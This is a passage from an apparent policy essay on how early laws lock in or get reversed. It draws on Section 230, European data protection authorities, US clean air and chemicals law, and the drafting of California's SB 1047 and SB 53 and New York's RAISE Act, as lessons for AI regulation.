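Chander argues that this protection helped young companies survive what investors call the valley of death, the period between an idea and a profitable business. He asks the reader to imagine investors in 2005 considering putting a hundred million dollars into a site with millions of users and heavy losses. If the site had to answer in court for every post, that money could go to lawyers. He sees the laws and rulings of the period as a "cobbled industrial policy" that European and Asian governments did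 not match. He also concedes that the policy disadvantaged people whom users harmed.

The argument is plausible, but its evidence is a comparison of a few places that differ in much besides law, including the supply of venture capital and the size of their home market. American companies led the world in software and computing before 1996, and Amazon and Yahoo were already trading. One of Chander's best examples, that Google and Yahoo kept their search servers out of Japan, concerns copyright, which Section 230 doesn't cover. (Google also helped to fund his research, as he discloses.)

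It is also unclear what American courts would have done without the statute. The Prodigy ruling came from a single state trial court, and a federal court had treated another service, CompuServe, as a distributor in 1991. Courts might have settled on the distributor rule. The European Union adopted a similar rule in 2000, protecting hosts that remove unlawful material once they know about it. Facebook and YouTube still operate there, though large companies can comply with such a rule more easily than start-ups. The early American choice probably mattered most to small companies and to people who wanted posts taken down.

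### Who defends it, and who has tried to repeal it

Large platforms have a mixed record of defending Section 230, though they should be its keenest supporters if the law created its own defenders. Meta still relies on it in court and has cited it in asking a Los Angeles judge to overturn a jury's verdict, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. But Doctorow (2026), a writer and long-standing defender of the law, says in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has repeatedly called for repeal, because Meta could afford the moderators and lawyers that smaller rivals could not. In 2021, Zuckerberg proposed a narrower change to Congress, under which platforms would have kept their protection if they had systems for finding and removing unlawful material. Either change would suit a company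 of Meta's size. Doctorow thinks the law's main beneficiaries are people who run small forums and servers.

In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, the first large exception to Section 230. It lets victims and state prosecutors pursue websites over sex trafficking and makes it a federal crime to run a site with the intent to promote prostitution. Facebook supported the bill, and the Senate passed it by 97 votes to 2. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days. Prosecutors then barely used the new crime, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found only one case by 2021. Twenty-two years of growth had not given the industry the power to block new legislation, at least not a narrow bill that few politicians would dare to oppose.

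Congress has not made a second exception of that kind since, although Joe Biden and Donald Trump both wanted to go much further. Biden said during the 2020 campaign that the law should be revoked. Trump vetoed that year's defence bill partly because it left Section 230 unchanged, but Congress overrode him, mostly because members wanted the defence bill.

CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* explains the deadlock well. In 2015, about three-quarters of voters in each party thought technology companies were good for the country. After the 2016 election, the parties turned against the companies for opposite reasons. Democrats wanted platforms to remove more harmful material, and Republicans thought platforms were removing too much conservative speech. Most members of Congress may want to change the law, but no particular change has majority support.

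Section 230 survived because its critics could not agree. The usual explanations for a policy's survival do not fit, since people had not forgotten Section 230, as they forget many of the policies that Freitas-Groff studied, and its largest beneficiaries defended it only half-heartedly. This kind of survival would hardly appear in Freitas-Groff's data, because voters in a referendum choose between one proposal and the existing law. It could easily appear in AI policy, where some critics of a weak federal law would want it made stricter and others would want it repealed.

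Outright repeal avoids the problem because nobody has to agree on a replacement first. In December 2025 five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would end the protection two years after enactment. Dick Durbin, one of its two lead sponsors, said it would "force Big Tech to come to the table", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity for Tech Companies*. Opponents warn that platforms would either censor too much or stop moderating (The Washington Times, 2026). The bill went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Quiver Quantitative's tracking page, *S. 3546*, showed no further action by June 2026. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress sits in January 2027.

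Congress has been more active on child safety, where its proposals add duties but leave the shield in place. The House passed a package in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). Several senators called it "toothless", and a Senate committee then advanced four rival proposals (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

### The courts narrow it again

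Judges have done more than legislators to weaken Section 230. Lawyers for young users now sue platforms over their design, such as features they say cause addiction, rather than over particular posts. In 2026 a New Mexico jury returned a $375 million verdict against Meta, and a judge later ordered the company to pay another $567 million into a youth mental health fund. A Los Angeles jury awarded a woman $6 million against Meta and YouTube.

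On 10 August 2026 a federal appeals court let some 2,400 similar lawsuits go ahead. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* that the court did not decide whether Section 230 covers product design. It held that the companies had appealed too early, because Section 230 is only a defence against liability and not a right to avoid the lawsuit altogether. If a trial judge wrongly denies a platform that defence, the platform must now usually go through the trial before it can appeal.

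Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complains that this costs Meta some money but could ruin a small website. In *section 230*, on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon also dispute the court's account of the history. They report that the legal scholar Jeff Kosseff sees the words "no cause of action may be brought", which negotiators added in 1996, as proof that the negotiators meant to stop lawsuits at the start. The judges read the same words as a precaution that added little. Masnick and Beadon also describe three or four years of earlier rulings that had already weakened Section 230's protection.

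State legislatures have had less success. Section 230 preempts inconsistent state laws, and the First Amendment also limits how states can regulate speech. In late July 2026 a federal appeals court blocked a Texas law that would have required platforms to monitor and filter content. Calvert (2026) writes in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred* that one judge's dissent would have weakened Section 230's protections.

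Section 230's wording therefore looks locked in, but its practical value does not. The wording has hardly changed in thirty years, under presidents of both parties. The practical value rose after 1997 and has fallen in the 2020s, both times mostly because judges changed how they read the statute. A company that relied on the text in 2010 would have correctly expected the wording to last but misjudged its risk of a trial. Early AI laws also contain phrases that courts haven't interpreted yet, so the first rulings on those phrases may matter as much as the votes that passed the laws.

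The shield also helped to create its own opposition by letting a few companies grow so large that parents, attorneys general and senators began to blame them for social problems. This self-undermining feedback took about twenty years to appear.

### Europe's data protection authorities

European governments made a different early choice by passing data protection laws that set up public authorities to supervise how companies and governments used personal records. Sweden passed its national law in 1973, West Germany and France followed later in the decade, and Britain passed one in 1984. At the time, the worry was about large computers in government offices.

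By the late 1980s the European Community was removing barriers to trade, but several members, including Italy and Greece, still had no privacy law. The Community adopted a strict privacy directive in 1995, even though industry opposed it and the European Commission, which proposes Community laws, had for years preferred to leave the subject to an existing treaty. The political scientist Abraham Newman argues in *Building Transnational Civil Liberties* (2008) that national privacy authorities forced the Community to act by using powers they already had. In 1989 the French authority would not let Fiat's French branch send staff records to Italy until Fiat promised by contract to protect them to French standards. The authorities warned that they would block other transfers to countries without privacy laws, which threatened the single market. The Commission proposed a directive in 1990.

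The directive then strengthened the authorities by requiring every member state to have one and giving them a joint advisory body at European level. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018, turned that body into a board that can settle disputes between the authorities. Each step gave more power to the authorities that had pushed for the previous one.

The United States nearly took a similar path. A 1974 Senate bill would have created a federal privacy board, but the final Privacy Act instead set up a temporary study commission, which reported in 1977 and closed. When American companies began collecting data online in the 1990s, no specialised agency had a reason to demand a privacy law or the power to hold up their business until Congress passed one.

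Newman's case is stronger than most claims about feedback because he documents specific acts, such as the Fiat decision, in which the mechanism operated. It is weaker on what would have happened without the authorities. The single market would probably still have pushed governments towards some common rule, and Germany, whose constitutional court had recognised a right over one's personal data in 1983, would have wanted a strict one. The authorities may have had more effect on when the directive passed and how strict it was than on whether it passed.

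They succeeded because they could stop something that companies and governments needed. An authority that could only publish advice would have had little leverage. By that standard, an AI body that tests models under voluntary agreements is poorly placed to press for stronger laws, however skilled its staff.

### The internet as a precedent for AI

People on both sides of the AI debate appeal to this history, though usually to different parts of it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses the internet as its main example of path dependence. Governor Newsom commissioned the report after vetoing SB 1047, and it influenced SB 53. It focuses on the design of the network, which the Department of Defense built for a small community of people who trusted one another, and hardly discusses the laws of the 1990s.

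Researchers were warning about poor security by the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program that he meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. Courts punished Morris, but nobody redesigned the network, and after it became commercial it had too many users and companies for anyone to do so. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the flaws were effectively locked in and that "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely".

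This is good evidence of technical lock-in. A network is worth more to each user when others follow the same conventions, which is one of Brian Arthur's conditions for increasing returns. The example is much weaker evidence about laws, because a legislature can change them for everyone at once. The account also omits later repairs, such as the encryption that now protects most web traffic, which engineers added on top of the old design, and it doesn't consider whether a more secure and more expensive network would have spread. Its estimate of the damage is hard to use, because one sentence puts the annual cost at millions of dollars and the next puts consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions. Bommasani and colleagues do acknowledge that developers can test AI in isolation and control its release more tightly than anyone could control the early internet.

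Bommasani and colleagues' history of tobacco bears more directly on AI law. After the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, cigarette companies lobbied for a single mild line of warning on each packet, which federal rules required from 1966. The federal rule preempted stronger state efforts, such as a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. In 1998 the companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general for an estimated $200 to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Tobacco is a clear case of an early federal ceiling doing harm. But Bommasani and colleagues deliberately chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, so their cases can't show how often early decisions matter.

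Opponents of state AI laws draw the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, credits Clinton with a "light touch regulatory approach to the internet" in the committee's *We Must Do Both*. He also told the Daily Caller News Foundation that choosing this approach over Europe's "heavy-handed" one "benefited America massively". *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, from the advocacy group Digital Liberty, names the Internet Tax Freedom Act as the model for a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, argues that experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork of state rules to be costly.

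The facts about American success are right, but light regulation is only one possible cause. Chander, who puts great weight on law, does not think it helped merely by leaving companies alone. The federal government had paid for the early internet, and Section 230 was an active intervention that took away people's right to sue. In a related point about AI, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that subsidies and some rules can also make an industry more competitive.

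The 1998 tax act was far narrower than the AI moratorium. It stopped a few kinds of tax and left states free to regulate online companies in other ways. Section 230 may not apply to AI models, because it protects websites from liability for what other people write, and a chatbot generates its own answers. Cox and Wyden have both said they do not think it covers generative AI.

The light-touch account also leaves out state laws. Congress never passed a general law requiring companies to tell customers when their data was stolen, so California required it from 2003, and by 2018 all fifty states had their own version. Complying with fifty different laws was a burden, but American internet companies came to dominate the world during those years.

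## Environmental law since 1970

In the 1960s American carmakers feared a patchwork of state rules, like the data breach laws that online companies later faced. Congress prevented this by writing national rules and letting only California set its own. That exception lasted almost sixty years before Congress began to dismantle it in 2025. Environmental law is old enough to show that a rule can outlast the people who wrote it and still be undone after people have grown used to it.

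### California's exception

California began statewide work on vehicle pollution in 1957, and Congress first regulated car exhaust in 1965. Other states then began to act, and manufacturers faced what a court later called an "anarchic patchwork". In 1967 Congress preempted state standards for new vehicles but let California apply for a waiver to enforce its own stricter standards. Senator George Murphy of California argued that his state would serve as "a testing agent" for the whole country. This history comes from Judge Beryl Howell's September 2026 ruling in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

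The Clean Air Act of 1970 made the national standards much tougher. Carmakers had to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by about 90 per cent within five years. They protested that they couldn't, and Congress postponed the deadlines more than once, but new cars largely met the standards by the early 1980s.

To get a waiver, California must determine that its standards, taken together, protect health at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA may refuse only if that determination was arbitrary, California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or the standards conflict with the Act's other requirements, such as giving manufacturers enough time. The EPA has granted more than a hundred waivers and has refused one in full only once.

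In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's vehicle emission standards if they copied them exactly and gave manufacturers two years' notice, so carmakers would never have to meet more than two sets of rules. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards. States following them accounted for about 40 per cent of the country's new cars and a quarter of its new heavy trucks. The first federal standards also came largely from California's, and Congress followed California in requiring on-board diagnostic equipment in new cars two years later.

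### What compliance did to the carmakers

David Vogel, whose history of business lobbying Pierson drew on, named this upward pull the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). When a large market adopts a strict rule, companies redesign their products to keep selling there. Once they have paid for the redesign, they lose little if other places adopt the same rule, and they gain if it burdens rivals who have not yet adapted. Vogel's European example is the German carmakers of the 1980s, who were more willing than their French and Italian competitors to accept strict standards at home because they already fitted catalytic converters to the cars they sold in America.

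The first Trump administration put the theory to a fair test in September 2019, when it withdrew part of a waiver the EPA had granted California in 2013. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen made their own agreements with California to keep cutting emissions, because they had already invested in cleaner fleets and saw growing demand for electric cars. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in court until after Joe Biden won the 2020 election.

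Later events fit Vogel's argument less well. Toyota and General Motors lobbied Congress in 2025 to cancel California's authority to end sales of petrol cars after 2035, according to the Reuters report *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). Truck makers had promised California in 2023 that they would meet its standards whatever the courts decided, but after Congress acted, Daimler, International, PACCAR and Volvo went further than the carmakers and sued, arguing in *Daimler Truck North America LLC* that federal law now preempted the state's rules.

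Perhaps the simplest explanation is that money spent on complying gives a company a reason to defend the standard it already meets, but no reason to want the next one. Carmakers design a catalytic converter once and fit it to every car, but the 2035 rule would have required them to make electric vehicles a rising share of their sales each year, whether or not enough people wanted them.

Oil refiners never came to support the rules. Carmakers can comply by selling cleaner cars, but the rules exist partly to reduce demand for what refiners sell. The refiners' and oil producers' associations opposed California's greenhouse gas waiver in 2009. By 2021 the refiners were arguing that a waiver was legally a "rule", which Congress could cancel by a fast procedure, and Congress did so in 2025. The associations were still fighting waivers in Howell's court in 2026.

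### Old power plants

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new power plants to meet national standards and left existing ones mainly to the states, which were usually more lenient. Exempting existing products or plants, known as grandfathering, is an easy concession for legislators because it spares the owners who would fight a rule, and future plants have no owners yet to object. Many in Congress expected the old plants to wear out and close.

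Pollution rules that apply only to new plants can keep old ones running longer. Suppose an old coal plant can go on making electricity for $50 a megawatt-hour, including repairs, and a new one could do it for $45. The utility will replace the old plant. If the law then adds $10 of pollution control to new plants only, the new plant costs $55 and the utility keeps repairing the old one. A stricter standard for new plants would prolong this further. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that in 2010, generating units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45 per cent of the electricity generated from fossil fuels but 75 per cent of the sulphur dioxide.

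In 1977 Congress tried to limit the exemption by requiring old plants to meet modern standards if their owners made major modifications. Utilities replaced equipment piece by piece and called the work routine maintenance. The federal government sued several of them in 1999. George W. Bush's administration then tried to widen the exemption for routine work, and a court blocked the change in 2006.

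The old plants cut sulphur dioxide sharply only after Congress capped the industry's total emissions in 1990. The law gave owners free permits, which they could sell, based on how much fuel their plants had burned in the past. After twenty years of exemption, owners expected Congress to compensate them for losing it.

### A weak chemicals law that lasted forty years

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 grandfathered about 62,000 chemicals already on the market. The EPA could restrict one only by showing that it posed an "unreasonable risk", and then had to choose the "least burdensome" remedy. Before it could order a company to test a chemical, it generally needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were widely exposed to it, and often only a test could have supplied evidence of danger. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos. A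 federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, and the agency largely stopped trying to restrict existing chemicals under the act. By the GAO's count in 2005, the EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals since 1976 and had required tests on fewer than 200.

Several things kept this law in place. Chemical companies had little reason to complain about it, and environmental groups had stronger laws on air and water to defend. The law also set no deadlines for reviewing old chemicals, so campaigners could not sue the EPA for missing one. Repeal or replacement would have required public alarm about particular chemicals, but the law led to so little testing that people were less likely to learn which ones were dangerous.

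Pressure from outside federal law finally led the industry's main association to say in 2009 that it supported reform. The 1976 act generally left states free to restrict chemicals that the EPA had not regulated, which in practice meant nearly all of them. In the 2000s Washington, Maine, California and other states passed their own chemical laws. The European Union began requiring companies to register their chemicals and supply safety data, and large American retailers started dropping products that worried their customers.

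The House passed a new chemicals law in May 2016 by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed it in June. The EPA must now review existing chemicals on a timetable and no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy. In return, the industry got preemption of many future state restrictions, although states kept those they had adopted before late April 2016. In 2024 the EPA banned the last kind of asbestos still imported, 35 years after it first tried to.

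The weak chemicals law of 1976 may have delayed a stronger one. In 1978 the discovery of buried chemical waste under homes at Love Canal, in New York State, became a national scandal, and within about two years Congress had passed a costly programme to clean up such sites. Without an existing chemicals law, Congress might have written a tougher one then. This is speculative, and business lobbies were growing stronger in the same years. But the 1976 law survived five changes of party in the presidency and a court case that clearly showed it did not work, which makes it one of the better examples of lock-in in American regulation.

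### Utilities that learned what they had agreed to

States rolled back their clean energy laws much faster. Most of these laws require utilities to get a rising share of their electricity from renewable sources. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), the political scientist Leah Stokes studied Arizona, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. She found that utilities and fossil fuel companies had often let the laws pass because they underestimated them, a problem she calls the "fog of enactment". Nobody knew how cheap wind and solar power would become or how much business the utilities would lose. Once the effects were visible, the utilities fought the laws in legislatures, before regulators and in the courts, and spent money on elections.

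Ohio's legislature passed its renewable energy requirement almost unanimously in 2008, froze it in 2014 and cut it in 2019. The 2019 law also subsidised two nuclear plants, and federal prosecutors later showed that the utility FirstEnergy had put about $60 million into a scheme controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House, who went to prison. Kansas made its requirement voluntary in 2015. In Arizona, the parent company of the largest utility eventually admitted spending more than $10 million on the 2014 elections for the utility's regulators.

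Texas, by contrast, strengthened its law at first. The state passed it early, in 1999. Wind developers then built quickly, and by 2005 they had enough allies to get the target raised. Even there, opponents kept regulators from enforcing a provision meant to help solar power. Stokes chose her states to explain how reversals happen, so her book can't show how common they are. Around thirty states have had binding requirements of this kind, and most have kept or strengthened them. Her evidence is still a serious problem for the view that laws gain strength with age, because opponents in Ohio and Arizona grew more determined once their states' laws had started to work.

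### Subsidies before costs

Jonas Meckling and colleagues were more hopeful in *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (*Science*, 2015). They argued that governments should first support clean industries, which gives some companies a stake in climate policy, and put a price on carbon emissions once those companies are strong enough to fight for it. Roughly two-thirds of the countries and regions that had a carbon price had adopted support for renewable energy first. This order fits their theory, but governments tend to do easy things before hard ones anyway, and a place where voters care about the climate will probably adopt both policies.

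California provides better evidence because the clean industry there had to defend the state's climate law. In 2010 two oil refiners paid for much of a ballot campaign to suspend it. Clean technology investors helped fund the opposing campaign, which outspent the measure's supporters, and voters rejected the measure by about 62 per cent to 38.

Congress had meanwhile tried the opposite order. In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap carbon emissions and let companies trade permits. Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010 without holding a vote. Supporters had spent years bargaining with large companies in Washington, and the political scientist Theda Skocpol later blamed them for building too little support elsewhere. When Democrats next held the presidency and both chambers, they dropped the carbon cap. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered roughly $370 billion for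 energy and climate, mostly as tax credits, and passed without any Republican votes.

Congress still passed a climate law twelve years after the failure, but the failure seems to have changed the law's design. Some of the delay came from elections, because Republicans held at least one chamber of Congress from 2011 until 2021.

The 2022 act was close to an experiment on Meckling's theory, and the theory has done poorly so far. Much of the new factory investment went to districts with Republican representatives, and 21 House Republicans signed a letter in March 2025 defending the credits. But almost all of them voted that July for a budget law that ended the credit for buying electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power. Support for nuclear power and much of the support for battery factories survived. Companies had less than three years to build anything, so the result may mainly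 reflect how long such coalitions take to form rather than whether they can.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the EPA sent Congress three of California's waivers, covering electric cars, electric trucks and smog-forming pollution from trucks, under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act lets the Senate cancel a new agency rule by a simple majority instead of the usual sixty votes. For decades the EPA had described waivers as decisions about one state's request, which the act doesn't cover. Both the GAO and the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, agreed that the act didn't cover waivers. The Senate adopted a new procedural ruling to bypass this advice and cancelled the waivers by slim majorities, and Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025.

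California and ten other states sued the same day. The government answered that "California lost a vote in Congress", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025). In February 2026 the judge said some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge", according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. In July an appeals court let associations of carmakers and car dealers join the case on the government's side, as recorded in the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. The case was still pending in November 2026.

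The EPA then tried the same approach again. In June and July 2026 it sent Congress six more waivers, one of them from 2009. On 2 September Howell issued a preliminary injunction covering the four sent in June, writing that the EPA wanted her to engage in "Orwellian doublethink" by treating the waivers as rules for one purpose only. The administration appealed within two weeks (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). The Senate had expected to vote that month but did not, and then effectively ran out of time. Senior Republican senators have since asked the appeals court to overturn the injunction (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). With Democrats taking over Congress in January 2027, a second round of cancellations looks unlikely soon.

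The other reversal concerns the EPA's December 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. Every federal limit on greenhouse gases from vehicles depended on it. The EPA made the finding after the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the agency could not refuse to decide the question for reasons unrelated to science, and an industry challenge failed in 2012, as Earthjustice's *Defending EPA’s Endangerment Finding and Vehicle Emissions Standards* recounts. On 12 February 2026 the agency rescinded both the finding and the vehicle limits, in what EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) calls the largest deregulatory action in American history.

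According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the EPA justifies the final rule by arguing that the Clean Air Act does not cover pollutants without direct local or regional effects, that American vehicles emit too little to matter, and that regulating them is costly and futile. In its 2025 proposal, the EPA had also argued that the science was too uncertain, but the program does not list this among the reasons for the final rule. If the courts accept the first argument, later administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the Act.

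The rescission of the endangerment finding took effect in April, according to E&E News' *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. Twenty-four states, health groups and an association of electric vehicle companies have asked a federal appeals court to strike down the rescission. The case was pending on 19 November, as was a separate challenge to the partial repeal of carbon limits on power plants (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

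Repeal has drawbacks for the industries that wanted it. The city of Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for climate damage under state law, and the companies and the Justice Department have told the Supreme Court that federal regulation leaves no room for such suits. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, points out that this argument is hard to reconcile with the EPA's position that it has no power over greenhouse gases. The department can still argue that the Constitution reserves such matters to the federal government, though Michael Gerrard, a Columbia law professor, thinks the repeal has weakened its case. A company that could be sued under the laws of fifty states may be better off with a weak federal rule than with none.

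California's standards have not become harder to undo with time, which is a problem for theories of lock-in. The EPA refused the state's greenhouse gas waiver in 2008, and a new administration granted it the next year. The EPA's partial withdrawal in 2019 lasted until March 2022. The 2025 resolutions forbid the EPA to reissue substantially the same waivers unless Congress passes a new law, so they may well last longer than the 2008 refusal or the 2019 withdrawal. The states that used California's rules made up forty per cent of the national car market but could not protect the rules, partly because members of Congress from the other states could outvote theirs.

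Much of the older system has survived, though. Congress has not removed the waiver provision from the Clean Air Act, and the EPA's 2026 rescission left in place the limits on carbon monoxide and other long-regulated car pollutants. The rollbacks mainly targeted the act's extension to greenhouse gases, which the parties have fought over since the 1990s, although one of the three cancelled waivers dealt with ordinary smog.

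### Features that lasted, and their AI equivalents

Statutory text lasted better than the permissions and findings agencies issued under it. The state AI laws are statutes, while the federal testing agreements and the voluntary reviews of June 2026 look more like California's waivers, which one administration can grant and another withdraw. If Congress preempted stricter state AI laws but let California apply for an exception, a hostile administration could refuse it. A clause protecting existing state laws, like the one in the 2016 chemicals act, would hold until Congress changed it.

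The history of that act is also an argument against combining a weak federal AI law with a ceiling on state rules. Despite forty years of failure under the 1976 law, the chemical companies did not negotiate until states began to act on their own. The FRONTIER Act's ceiling would prevent states from applying the same pressure on the subjects the act covers.

Durable rules also let parties other than the agency enforce them. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let citizens sue polluters, and the EPA too if it failed to carry out a required duty. States and environmental groups went to court to make the agency consider greenhouse gases. By contrast, only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's penalties against developers, so the law could go unenforced under an attorney general with other priorities.

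Carmakers accepted one-time costs but fought costs that rose every year. SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework is cheap and mostly fixed, so companies will probably tolerate it. Stokes's account of utilities suggests that if a law's demands grow with the models' abilities, companies that raised no objection when it passed may return to the legislature once they learn what it costs them.

Companies that sell what a law requires can help protect it. Makers of emission controls formed an association in 1976 and have lobbied for clean air rules ever since. Outside auditors are the nearest AI equivalent, but the fate of the 2022 tax credits suggests that a business only two or three years old can't protect the law that created it.

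Grandfathering should matter less for AI than it did for power plants, because developers replace their models far more often than utilities replace boilers. The European Union gave models already on sale in August 2025 two extra years to comply, and most of them will be obsolete by then. The exception is models with published weights, which other people can keep running and modifying for as long as they like. The old dispute over routine maintenance could still return, because SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, and developers update their models constantly.

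## What each American AI bill did to the next one

Only a few people write frontier AI bills, and they read one another's drafts. Under Pierson's theory, this should lead later bills to reuse the definitions and structure of earlier ones, even when their sponsors disagree about how strict to be. Comparing the texts is a good way to check this, because long passages of shared wording rarely arise by accident. But the comparison can't show whether a later bill would have been different without the earlier one, since the same companies may have pushed both legislatures toward similar rules by raising the same objections.

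### What SB 1047 contained

California's legislature passed Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, in late August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety protocol. After training, the developer had to test the model, and could not release it if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

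The bill would also have required an outside auditor to check each developer every year from 2026. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved yearly updates to the compute thresholds. Data centres would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

The attorney general could have sued for damages, including punitive damages. Where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also have sought a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and $60 million. Harm alone would not have made a developer liable, because a court would also have considered whether the developer had taken reasonable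 care, partly by comparing its safety protocol with those of its competitors.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He did not specifically object to the audits, the shutdown requirement or the fines.

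Wiener's next bill, SB 53, neither covered more models nor sorted them by use, although a literal reading of the veto message called for both. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserved its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although its findings state that models from smaller companies may one day need further legislation. It dropped the ban on risky releases, the shutdown requirement, the board, the damages and the checks on data centre customers. Wiener seems to have taken the veto to mean that SB 1047 was too strict, not that it came too early. The governor's staff may also have told him things that the message left out.

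### How SB 53 shrank

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to write a report on frontier AI, which was published in June 2025. Early that year, SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster that had also been part of SB 1047. In July, Wiener added requirements for safety plans and incident reports. So the report, or the political cover it provided, revived some of the proposals that the veto had blocked.

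The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, shows that the bill followed the experts' advice on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection but departed from it on company size. The experts had warned against thresholds based on developer size because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. Business groups quoted that warning in opposing the bill.

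The experts had also stressed independent evaluation, and an earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030. The committee had approved the bill 10–0 before Wiener narrowed it to address opponents' concerns. By the 5 September version, the audit requirement was gone, the maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for heavier duties had risen from $100 million to $500 million. The attorney general had also lost the power to redefine which developers the law covered. Instead, a state department would advise the legislature each year on whether to change the definitions.

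The veto therefore explains only some of the cuts made between 2024 and 2025. The audit requirement survived the veto and was dropped in ordinary bargaining a year later, though the risk of a second veto may have strengthened the opponents' position. Anthropic supported the resulting bill, SB 53. It told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before.

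Some of the cuts are easy to miss. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. The nearest equivalent in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is a statement in the opening findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", and nobody can sue a company for ignoring a finding.

SB 53 also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) within 72 hours if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, so if spies stole a frontier model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53.

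SB 53 added a requirement that large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer that breaks its own published safety plan can also face a fine. But the company writes the plan and may weaken it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

### New York writes one law and adopts another

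New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53, and much of it came from California's vetoed SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) had the same compute and cost thresholds as SB 1047, a similar ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both texts define an incident to include the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights. RAISE's maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. These are 10 and 30 per cent of $100 million, the computing cost at which SB 1047's coverage began. The match looks like borrowing, though the drafters may simply have liked round numbers. RAISE left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, audits and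 board.

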